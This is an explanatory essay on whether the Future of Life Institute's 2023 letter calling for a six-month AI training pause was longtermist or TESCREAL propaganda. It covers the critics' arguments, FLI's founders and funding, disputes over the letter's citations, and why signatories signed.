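# The claim that the 2023 AI pause letter was longtermist or TESCREAL propaganda

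## The 2023 pause letter and what its critics said about it

In the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, eight days before the date on the letter. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused.

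Some critics, including Timnit Gebru, Émile P. Torres and Emily Bender, said that the letter came from an organisation committed to longtermism, a moral view that gives great weight to the far future, and that it drew attention away from people whom AI systems were already hurting. Gebru and Torres place longtermism in a larger group of ideologies that they call TESCREAL. The bluntest version of the criticism is that the pause letter was longtermist or TESCREAL propaganda.

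### What FLI asked for, and how the letter spread

FLI wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer. If the laboratories did not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay there, and proposed measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. In the letter, FLI also asked policymakers for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

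The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Someone shared the embargoed text on social media too early, and people added false names before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was ready to publish it widely. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cites a Vice report that the false names included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. FLI's PDF copy of 5 May gives 27,565 signatures, and the web page now shows 31,810. The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

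FLI says its own staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits, and that the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Claims about why the letter was written are therefore about a small group of drafters, and why some 30,000 people signed it is a separate question.

Many people disliked the letter for reasons unrelated to anyone's philosophy. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) collected some of them. The investor Daniel Petre expected Chinese and Russian developers to continue anyway, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it.

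### Longtermism and the TESCREAL bundle

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and is only partly longtermist. Longtermists care a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kessler, a London School of Economics scholar critical of longtermism, traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, to effective altruism, and to talk in Silicon Valley.

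The pause letter's critics did not all mean the same thing by "longtermist". Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, used the word in a strong sense. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres described the longtermist as someone for whom the value of present action "depends almost entirely on the far future effects". One estimate is that 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe, most of them in computer simulations, whereas 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. If one simply multiplies probabilities by numbers of lives, an action that raises the chance of that future by one part in a trillion trillion is worth 10^34 lives, which outweighs anything that could be done for people alive now. The weaker view, which treats the long-run future as one key priority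 among several, does not have this consequence.

At the other extreme, The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* defines longtermism as the belief that AI poses long-term or existential risks to humanity's future. On that definition, everyone who worries that AI could cause extinction is a longtermist, whatever they think about future generations, so the charge against the letter is true almost by definition and not very informative.

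TESCREAL is an acronym, which Torres introduced publicly in a Twitter thread in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter appeared. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June essay for Truthdig, went through the letters one by one. In Torres's terms they stand for:

- Transhumanism, the project of re-engineering the human species into a superior "posthuman" one, immortal perhaps, or far more intelligent. Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle.
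- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that technology, perhaps through AI that improves itself, will outrun human comprehension and bring about a radically different future.
- Cosmism, in the modern form of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hopes that humans will merge with machines, upload their minds and eventually engineer spacetime.
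- Rationalism, the movement that formed around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and whose members try to reason better.
- Effective altruism, which Torres describes as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics.
- Longtermism, the "galaxy brain" on top.

Torres groups these ideologies together because they have a shared history, overlapping membership and a common hope that advanced technology will bring a utopia of trillions of posthuman people spread across space. Torres accordingly defines existential risk as any event that would prevent such a utopia. This is much narrower than the usual definition, and a person can fear human extinction without supporting any of these ideologies.

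The essay also defines "TESCREAList" in two ways, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". An effective altruist who reads LessWrong fits the second definition but may well not fit the first. Torres also applies the label to both the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, and Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped, and places FLI between them as a "moderate". A reader therefore cannot tell from the label whether someone would sign a letter asking for a pause.

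Gebru and Torres set out the full thesis in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that the moral framework behind much of the drive to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They write that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people pursuing AGI, who build systems that harm marginalised groups and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, for which safety protocols are possible.

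The historical link to eugenics is through transhumanism. Torres points out that early transhumanists included leading eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Transhumanists would use genetic engineering and other technology to change people directly, whereas older eugenicists tried to change who had children. The paper criticizes the drive to build AGI, so applying its criticism to a letter that asks laboratories to slow down requires a further argument. Both authors have argued elsewhere that hope for an AGI utopia and fear of an AGI apocalypse are two sides of one belief.

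### Who said what

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was among the first to make the connection. In a Twitter thread in the days after the letter became public, she called FLI "a longtermist operation". She objected partly to the letter's picture of AI. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes her agreeing that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race and adding that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'". Her own concerns were concentrated power, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems.

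Torres told the same magazine that longtermists had created the problem they now feared. In Torres's account, they promoted AGI as "this messianic thing that's going to save humanity", billionaires believed them, companies began building what they thought were its precursors, "and then suddenly they're freaking out". Torres also complained that the letter "says nothing about social justice" and did not acknowledge harm that OpenAI had already caused, such as the very low pay of Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic material for ChatGPT. These are serious accusations of recklessness and misplaced concern, but Torres treats the longtermists' fear as real, which fits badly with the idea that the letter was a cover for something else.

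The most considered version came on 31 March, when Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (2023) published a joint statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. All four had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. FLI had cited the paper in the letter's first footnote, which displeased some of its authors. The statement agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, and the four said they had proposed some of these themselves. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's good parts.

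Two passages carry the ideological charge. In one, which Devin Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter they say 'ignores the actual harms'* quoted for TechCrunch, they described the letter's hypothetical risks as the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores the actual harm AI systems do today. They named three kinds of harm that, they said, FLI had left out:

- the exploitation of workers and massive theft of data, for the profit of a few companies;
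- a flood of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and endangers the information ecosystem;
- the concentration of power in few hands.

In the other passage, which the writer Axbom reproduced, they said they were "not surprised" to see such a letter from "a longtermist organization like the Future of Life Institute". They described FLI as generally aligned with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people, and added that it is dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

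In the rest of the statement, the four said that companies should instead document and disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for what their products put out. They wanted the people AI affects most, such as migrants at "digital border walls", artists and gig workers, to have a say. In a footnote, they objected that FLI had listed eugenics as an example of something only "potentially catastrophic". The objection to the wording is reasonable, but FLI was listing technologies that society had rightly "hit pause" on, so the footnote is poor evidence of sympathy for eugenics.

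Mitchell went further in an interview the same day. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and asserted priorities and "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". This was the closest any of the four came that week to a claim about the letter's purpose, but Mitchell did not say that FLI wrote the letter to benefit its supporters.

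The description of FLI spread quickly. Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause* called it a "long-termist organisation" the following week, and a press report quoted in *Tech leaders, scientists, etc., call for pause in AI development* cited unnamed experts who argued that the letter "promotes a longtermist perspective". By August, The Star's *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* (2023), an AFP story, was presenting longtermism as the philosophy that had turned the whole AI debate towards extinction.

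The word TESCREAL entered the criticism a little later. The joint statement mentions only longtermism. Bender and Gebru discussed both the TESCREAL bundle and the letter in an interview with the comedian Adam Conover, which *A good and lively conversation about bad, tired AI* (2023) recommended to its readers in April. In the June essay, Torres wrote that the TESCREAL ideologies explain why organisations like FLI were "frantically calling" for a pause. Gebru made a similar argument in the Truthdig conversation. In her view, the same circle of people founds a company to bring about a good AGI, loses control of it, panics and starts again. She said this happened with DeepMind and then with OpenAI, and that the pause letter was the latest panic. As evidence, she said that Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, the next day. Musk actually announced xAI in July 2023, more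 than three months after the letter, but the general point that he was calling for a pause while preparing to compete does not depend on her dates.

Named critics did apply the term TESCREAL to the pause letter, but none of them called it propaganda in these texts. The word appears in the letter itself, where FLI asks whether machines should be allowed to fill our information channels with "propaganda and untruth". Calling the letter propaganda summarizes what the critics said, but more harshly than most of their own sentences do. Propaganda here means messaging that promotes an ideology under cover of another purpose. The critics come closest to alleging such cover in the 2024 paper, where Gebru and Torres write of people who use the language of safety to evade accountability, but that passage describes the AGI movement at large.

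### Three claims inside the charge

The critics' charge combines several claims. One, about the letter's origins, is that FLI's founders and funders are longtermists or hold related views. This can be checked against grant lists, tax filings and the founders' and donors' own writings, and it would be undermined if most of the money came from people with no such commitments. The answer also depends on how loosely the labels are used, since Torres's wider definition of a TESCREAList includes many people whom the narrower one leaves out. Even if the claim is wholly true, it doesn't settle the rest of the charge, because longtermists can write a letter whose reasons have nothing to do with people not yet born.

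Calling the letter "propaganda" depends on the claim about purpose, that the letter served to promote the ideology. This claim is harder to establish. Good evidence for it would be a statement by the drafters that they meant to spread longtermism, an argument in the letter that fails without a longtermist premise, or signatories who found that they had endorsed something other than what they had read. Evidence against it would be signatories who knew what sort of organisation FLI was and signed for their own reasons, or openness by FLI about its views, because stating a view in public is ordinary advocacy.

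The letter's talk of extinction is weak evidence either way, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be a catastrophe on nearly any moral view. Torres explains that longtermists differ in regarding the loss of all the people who would have lived later as far worse than those deaths.

Another criticism is that the letter, and talk of existential risk in general, takes attention and resources away from present harms (discrimination, misinformation, exploited labour, concentrated power). This is a claim about effects, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the letter had an ideological purpose. It would gain support if press coverage, funding or lawmakers' interest in present harms fell below expected levels after March 2023, or if people in experiments cared less about those harms after reading about existential risk. If concern for present harms held steady or grew, that would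 count against it. Counting the letter's sentences about speculative dangers cannot settle the matter, because a letter mostly about those dangers can still increase the total attention that AI receives.

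## Who founded and funded the Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in March 2014. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article on FLI lists their professions. Max Tegmark is a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype, and Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Viktoriya Krakovna is a research scientist at DeepMind, and Meia Chita-Tegmark was a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. The same five still made up the board in 2024, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, ProPublica's record of FLI's tax filings.

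### The founders' views

The clearest sign of longtermist thinking among the founders is Tegmark's 2017 book about AI, *Life 3.0*, which has a chapter on how life could spread through the universe over the next billion years and beyond. This is close to the future of space colonies that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors attributed to FLI, although Tegmark describes many possible futures and asks readers which they would prefer. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge two years before FLI.

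Aguirre fits the critics' description less well. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AGI and superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the hope for a posthuman utopia that Torres puts at the centre of TESCREAL. But he wrote it two years after the pause letter, so it is weak evidence of his views in 2023. Co-founding FLI isn't by itself evidence that Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark are longtermists, because whether FLI is longtermist is itself in dispute.

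In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) responds to the question of whether it is a longtermist or effective altruist organisation by saying that it is "not affiliated with the Effective Altruist movement or longtermism". Longtermism is a view with no membership, so FLI could truthfully deny an affiliation with it even if every director were a longtermist.

Effective altruists have long taken an interest in FLI. *Future of Life Institute*, a reference wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes FLI's work as reducing existential risk and lists grants from two funders close to the movement. It seems that at least two of the five founders have worked with ideas close to longtermism, and that all five chose to work on extreme risks. That makes FLI longtermist on a loose definition, but the evidence falls well short of meeting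 Torres's much stricter one.

### Jaan Tallinn's several roles

Tallinn is a founder, an unpaid director and a donor, and he also invests in AI companies. He invested early in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. FLI refuses donations from companies trying to build AGI, and its current finance page lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. That rule doesn't cover shares a director owns personally.

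It is unclear whether Tallinn's investments would have given him more reason to support or oppose a pause in March 2023. A pause would have stopped Anthropic from training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but it would also have stopped OpenAI, which was ahead, from extending its lead.

FLI has changed how it describes Jaan Tallinn's influence. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances*, with figures for 2024, said that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The 2026 version describes him as one of five directors who make decisions together and are all covered by a single conflict-of-interest policy. It adds that "no other donor" influences FLI's positions, which still concedes that he does, and FLI's FAQ page still treats him as the exception. The new wording therefore changes little. Tallinn plainly has influence, but he has it as a director and would have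 it even if he had never given FLI any money.

A conflict-of-interest policy matters for board members as well as donors. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 disclose $333,185 in consulting fees to one board member and $470,826 in pay to another. These payments give the two directors a personal stake in FLI's survival, but they are not evidence about ideology.

### Musk's money and the Reuters correction

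Musk was FLI's first large donor. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Galef (2015) announced on FLI's behalf that the money would fund a worldwide research programme "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity". FLI reported about $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020. If all of Musk's $10 million pledge passed through its accounts in those years, he supplied roughly three-quarters of that total.

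In Musk's case, the claim about origins has good support in his own words. EA Forum's *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that about half his money was meant to help establish a city on Mars "to ensure continuation of life" if a meteor hit Earth or a world war broke out. In 2022 he called *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's defence of longtermism, "a close match for my philosophy".

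Funders close to effective altruism gave much less. The EA Forum entry puts the total from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in the movement, at $1.9 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists general-support grants of between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, totaling $626,000. The rest of the $1.9 million came earlier. The other funder in the entry is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $500,000. Most of the money this fund distributes comes from Tallinn, so counting it as a separate longtermist donor partly counts him twice.

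Two days after the letter became public, Reuters described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor. It later corrected this to "a major donor". The mistake is understandable, since the Musk Foundation's €3,531,696 was the largest donation to FLI listed for 2021 in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby European Union institutions declare their funding.

That sum is almost exactly $4 million at the exchange rate of late December 2021. Teslarati also reports a $4 million gift from the Musk Foundation to FLI but dates it to 2022. FLI reported only $21,898 in contributions for 2022, so the two reports are probably about the same gift.

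The register left out a much larger donation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI tokens with a reported value of $665.8 million, more than 160 times the Musk Foundation's gift. He may be missing because FLI listed only gifts of ordinary money, or only gifts from organisations, but this is a guess.

Tax filings show that Buterin gave FLI far more than Musk did. FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, all but about $4.7 million of it from Buterin. That remainder is large enough to include the Musk Foundation's $4 million. "Primary donor" was probably a fair description of Musk up to 2020, but it was badly wrong by the time of the pause letter.

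### Buterin's gift and his break with FLI

The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin an enormous number of their tokens as a marketing stunt, and he gave some of them to FLI. In a post on X on 13 March 2026, quoted at length in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he wrote that he gave because FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing the major existential risks (biology, nuclear weapons and AI), promoting peace, and helping people know the truth when others are trying to mislead them.

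Concern about existential risk is common among longtermists, but this account does not depend on the value of people not yet born. Some effective altruists wondered whether they had influenced Buterin. In a 2021 discussion collected in *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, Greg Colbourn wrote that he was not sure they could claim credit, "but we might well have had some influence", which is too tentative to be strong evidence.

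Buterin had expected that FLI could sell only $10–25 million worth of the tokens before the price collapsed. According to Bitcoinist, FLI raised about $500 million. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Explains $500M SHIB Gift, Pushes Back on AI Regulation Campaigns* instead gives $500 million as the combined total for FLI and CryptoRelief, a COVID-19 relief fund for India.

FLI's tax filings fit the first version better. FLI reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. Subtracting both from the $665.8 million leaves about $450 million. The estimate is rough because some of the losses may have come from other investments that FLI bought with the proceeds. FLI also ended 2021 with net assets of $537 million, which is very hard to reconcile with a $500 million total that it shared with another charity.

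FLI's fortune came largely from market luck. A donor who thought he was giving at most $25 million ended up giving perhaps twenty times as much. This makes it harder to see the money as part of a plan by rich longtermists to shape the AI debate.

Most of Buterin's gift had left FLI's accounts before the pause letter. FLI reported $379 million in expenses for 2022 and finished that year with $11.6 million in net assets. Part of the gift went to the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation that FLI set up with a grant of $162.6 million, according to *Future of Life Institute* by Kindora, a database of grantmakers. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but FLI's audited accounts show only $26.7 million in grants for that year, so the date must be wrong. FLI spent enough to cover the grant only in 2022, and only Buterin's gift could have paid for it.

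Some of the money has since come back to FLI. Lightcone gave it $45.2 million in 2025, more than 99 per cent of FLI's revenue, and FLI's executive director, Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, names Lightcone as FLI's only large donor for 2025. The entry does not show that the money very probably came from Buterin originally. The EU register also obscured a large donor in 2021.

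Buterin distanced himself from FLI in his March 2026 post. He said it had moved away from the programme he had agreed to fund and towards large-scale political and cultural campaigning about AI. In his view, political action backed by very large sums of money can easily produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it.

His example was biosafety, where he said FLI's main approach was to put safeguards into AI models and machines that synthesise biological material, to stop them from making anything dangerous. He thinks this is fragile because there are many ways around such safeguards, and that people who depend on them may then want to ban open-source AI. After that, he thinks, they may want to help one trusted company dominate the world, which would turn everyone else into an enemy. But he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports, for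 its aim of keeping humans in charge and its warning about concentrated power.

Buterin had liked FLI's broad programme on existential risk but disliked its later lobbying. He did not complain that FLI was too longtermist. FLI says that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and his public disagreement makes this easier to believe. His gift was unconditional, so he had no obvious way to make FLI change course. He wrote the post three years after the pause letter, about FLI's later direction, so it is not evidence that he opposed the letter in 2023.

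### What a funder's views can show

Critics have a reasonable case that FLI is close to longtermism, but a much weaker one that longtermist organisations bankrolled it. Musk, the main early donor, endorsed longtermism in his own words, and Tallinn has spent years on existential risk. But nearly all the money came from Buterin, whose stated reasons for giving do not depend on longtermism. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave $2.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the contributions FLI reported up to the end of 2022.

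But if every founder and donor were a committed longtermist, that would be a good reason to look closely at FLI's priorities. An organisation with such founders will probably notice a risk of extinction before it notices a biased hiring system, and someone who learned about AI only from FLI would get a one-sided view. FLI's leanings also matter wherever it asks readers to trust its judgement, for example about how likely a catastrophe is.

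FLI's founders and funders matter much less for statements that readers can check in some other way. If FLI says that AI developers cannot reliably predict or control their own systems, readers can test this by looking at the systems and asking people who study them. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The same standard applies to FLI's critics. DAIR began with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others, and it would be silly to dismiss the joint statement of March 2023 because of what those foundations' trustees believe.

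Agreement between FLI and its donors also doesn't show that the donors influenced it. People tend to give money to organisations that already share their concerns. FLI was working on the risks of AI before Musk's gift in January 2015 and for years before Buterin's, so its views would resemble its donors' views even if no donor had asked for anything. A grant that required the campaign, or a draft that changed after a donor read it, would be better evidence that money shaped the pause letter.

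The most direct evidence about Musk's involvement is Tegmark's statement to Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Tegmark also said he found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was using it to slow down his competitors. Tegmark had an obvious interest in saying so, but his statement is consistent with FLI's account that its own staff wrote the text with outside advice. Teslarati describes Musk as an adviser to FLI, but FLI's tax filings do not list him as a director or officer.

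Any ideological influence on the letter is more likely to have come from the founders than from the donors. Tegmark was FLI's president and Aguirre its executive director when the staff wrote the letter, so their views could have influenced it without any donor's involvement.

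## What the letter says and why people signed it

In the letter, which is about 600 words long, staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argue that AI systems are becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that laboratories are racing to build stronger ones that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control. They argue that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. FLI thought nobody had such grounds in March 2023, so it wanted the laboratories to pause and work on safety.

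### Fears about nonhuman minds and loss of control

FLI expressed its fears in four rhetorical questions. Two fit the critics' reading well: whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. FLI also quoted its own Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference it held in 2017, according to which advanced AI could mean a profound change in "the history of life on Earth". Tegmark had also written about AI on the scale of the history of life in *Life 3.0*.

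The footnotes emphasize existential risk even more than the letter's text does. FLI listed twelve works as evidence that AI can pose profound risks. Seven are mainly about AI systems escaping human control or causing an existential catastrophe, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's own book. Three are mainly about the effects of language models on people and jobs, and two mix the subjects.

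The letter contains nothing about people not yet born, settling space or trillions of digital people. The word "existential" appears only in the titles of cited works and the names of signatories' organisations, and "extinction" doesn't appear at all. FLI also treats replacement by nonhuman minds as a danger, whereas the transhumanists Torres describes look forward to superior successors. This difference is only weak evidence against the TESCREAL label, because a transhumanist could welcome some successors and fear others.

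The argument also works without a longtermist premise, since losing control of AI would harm people alive now. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that an uncontrolled AI system kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, which would justify a six-month delay on nearly any moral view. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives, and the risk could look more urgent than biased hiring software only if one also counted the huge number of possible future people. FLI gave no probability in the letter, but it wrote about systems laboratories were already racing to build, which suggests it thought the chance was much higher than one in a billion.

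*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay by Brennan in the magazine Asterisk, makes a similar point about the wider dispute. People who worry about advanced AI generally expect it soon, and hardly any of them reason from a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years, whatever they think about future generations.

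### Nearer harms and requests to governments

FLI's other two questions are whether to let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". It adds that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which is close to the critics' complaint about concentrated power.

Some critics thought FLI had distorted even these nearer harms. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreed that misinformation, the impact on labour and safety are risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". They have a point about jobs, because nothing AI was doing to workers in 2023 came close to the loss of all jobs. FLI also left out discrimination, the taking of other people's data and the treatment of the workers who label it.

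Most of the policy requests make sense whichever harm one fears most. Regulators, liability, audits and watermarks would help against fraud and misinformation as well as a loss of control. So would institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". Two requests fit an existential-risk agenda more closely. Tracking large pools of computing power would help governments find out who could train the next, more powerful system. Public money for technical safety research would go to a field that FLI had funded with Musk's donation. Mitchell's remark about a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI" fits this request for research money best, if it fits any.

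DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* agrees with several of these requests, but the passage that Fox Business quotes names only watermarking and systems for tracing where media comes from. Its summary asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. FLI's proposals for audits and liability would serve accountability, and it also wanted research to make AI systems more transparent, but it proposed nothing about labour practices.

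FLI put the pause in the letter's title, so signatories could see the less popular idea even if the popular requests were included to win support for it.

### The dispute over citations

FLI opens the letter by claiming that extensive research has shown that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be profoundly dangerous for society. *Stochastic Parrots* is the first of the twelve works in the supporting footnote.

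Gebru replied on Twitter that her paper warns against this kind of exaggeration. The Mail & Guardian reported her complaint that FLI had cited the paper while claiming more or less "the opposite of what we say". In their joint statement, she and her co-authors wrote that describing software as if it were a mind "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the text it produces. They think the danger comes from companies and from people who trust the output too much, and that exaggerating what the systems can do makes both problems worse.

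Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, objected for a different reason, though she takes existential risk seriously and agreed with parts of the letter. She had co-written a 2022 paper arguing that AI already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war, climate change and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, stood by it and said it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

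Tegmark replied to the objections: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." This is a fair rule, since scholars often cite people they disagree with about other things, but FLI broke it. The sentence is about AI with human-competitive intelligence, and *Stochastic Parrots* denies that language models have such intelligence. Dori-Hacohen's paper doesn't contradict the sentence, but it gives it little support because it is about risks that arise without human-level AI.

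FLI may have thought that the language models of 2023 were already human-competitive, which would have made research on their harms seem relevant. Even so, the citation was careless, and the four had good reason to be annoyed. It is much harder to tell whether FLI was borrowing the credibility of its likely critics or trying to include them, because it would have cited them either way.

### What early signatories told two students

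Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed. Both were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote the paper for a course. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. People without time for an interview could fill in an online form, which had open questions about their motives and statements to rate from 1 to 5, including one on whether the letter reflected their own thoughts.

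Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause. Several disliked the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the well-known names to give the letter some public impact. One anonymous signatory admitted not reading all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average the sentiment matched his own.

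The signatories mainly wanted to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, which is hard to do alone when competitors are rushing ahead. Others wanted regulators to move faster. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

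A few interviewees shared FLI's focus on existential risk. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a one per cent chance of eradicating humankind. Many more talked about more immediate problems. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs, and others worried about phishing, cloned voices, political manipulation and AI weapons.

The signatories shared some of the critics' concerns. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, feared that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that Kenyan content moderators were poorly paid and lacked psychological support. Torres had complained that FLI left out almost the same issue. Struckman and Kupiec discuss the moderators' treatment under "AI colonialism", a term for how AI development can repeat colonial patterns through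 cheap labour and cultural influence. Winfield also thought it absurd to build ever more complex AI during a climate emergency, although very few others mentioned the environment.

The study shows that some people signed with these motives, but it can't show how common the motives were among some 30,000 signatories. Three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and the method favoured academics, whose addresses are easy to find. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public ridicule of the letter's more apocalyptic passages, so some signatories may have played down their agreement with them. Respondents rarely mentioned longtermism, future generations or FLI, but neither form included a question about them, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

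### Replies from better-known signatories

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, gave the fullest public defence. He wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that people should judge the letter "by what it says, not who wrote it", and that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risk as about long-term risk. In a later post, he admitted that he had "held [his] nose" at the hype about artificial general intelligence. He would have preferred a moratorium on releasing AI systems widely, which he had proposed a month earlier with a Canadian member of parliament, but he thought a coalition was more important.

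He also responded to the joint statement by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors. He agreed that exploitative practices were a legitimate and important concern, but objected to making them "the focus" when misinformation and cybercrime were serious too. Given everything they had written against large language models, he thought they had missed a chance to oppose building GPT-5.

Marcus overstated the distance between FLI and the signatories. He cited Bengio as someone with nothing to do with FLI, but FLI says it consulted him on the text. In the later post, he listed Krakovna among the people unconnected with FLI's long-term risk movement, although she is one of FLI's five founders. His point does hold for many other signatories, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu.

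Bengio's explanation is more useful because he had some part in the drafting. FLI names him as one of two experts who advised on the letter, though it doesn't say how much of the wording was his. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he signed because people could use machines that pass for human to manipulate politics, and because ever more powerful tools could concentrate power and so endanger democracy. On existential and long-term risks, he wrote that he was "not aligned with many of the things" written under the name of longtermism. He thought that risks become more uncertain the further away they are, and that harm to people alive today "should not be put aside".

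Russell, the other adviser, was more concerned about control. In a Guardian article that Struckman and Kupiec quote, he described asking Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of a paper on GPT-4, whether the system had developed its own goals and was acting on them. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Russell was asking about a product already on sale, though Gebru and Bender would regard the question as misguided.

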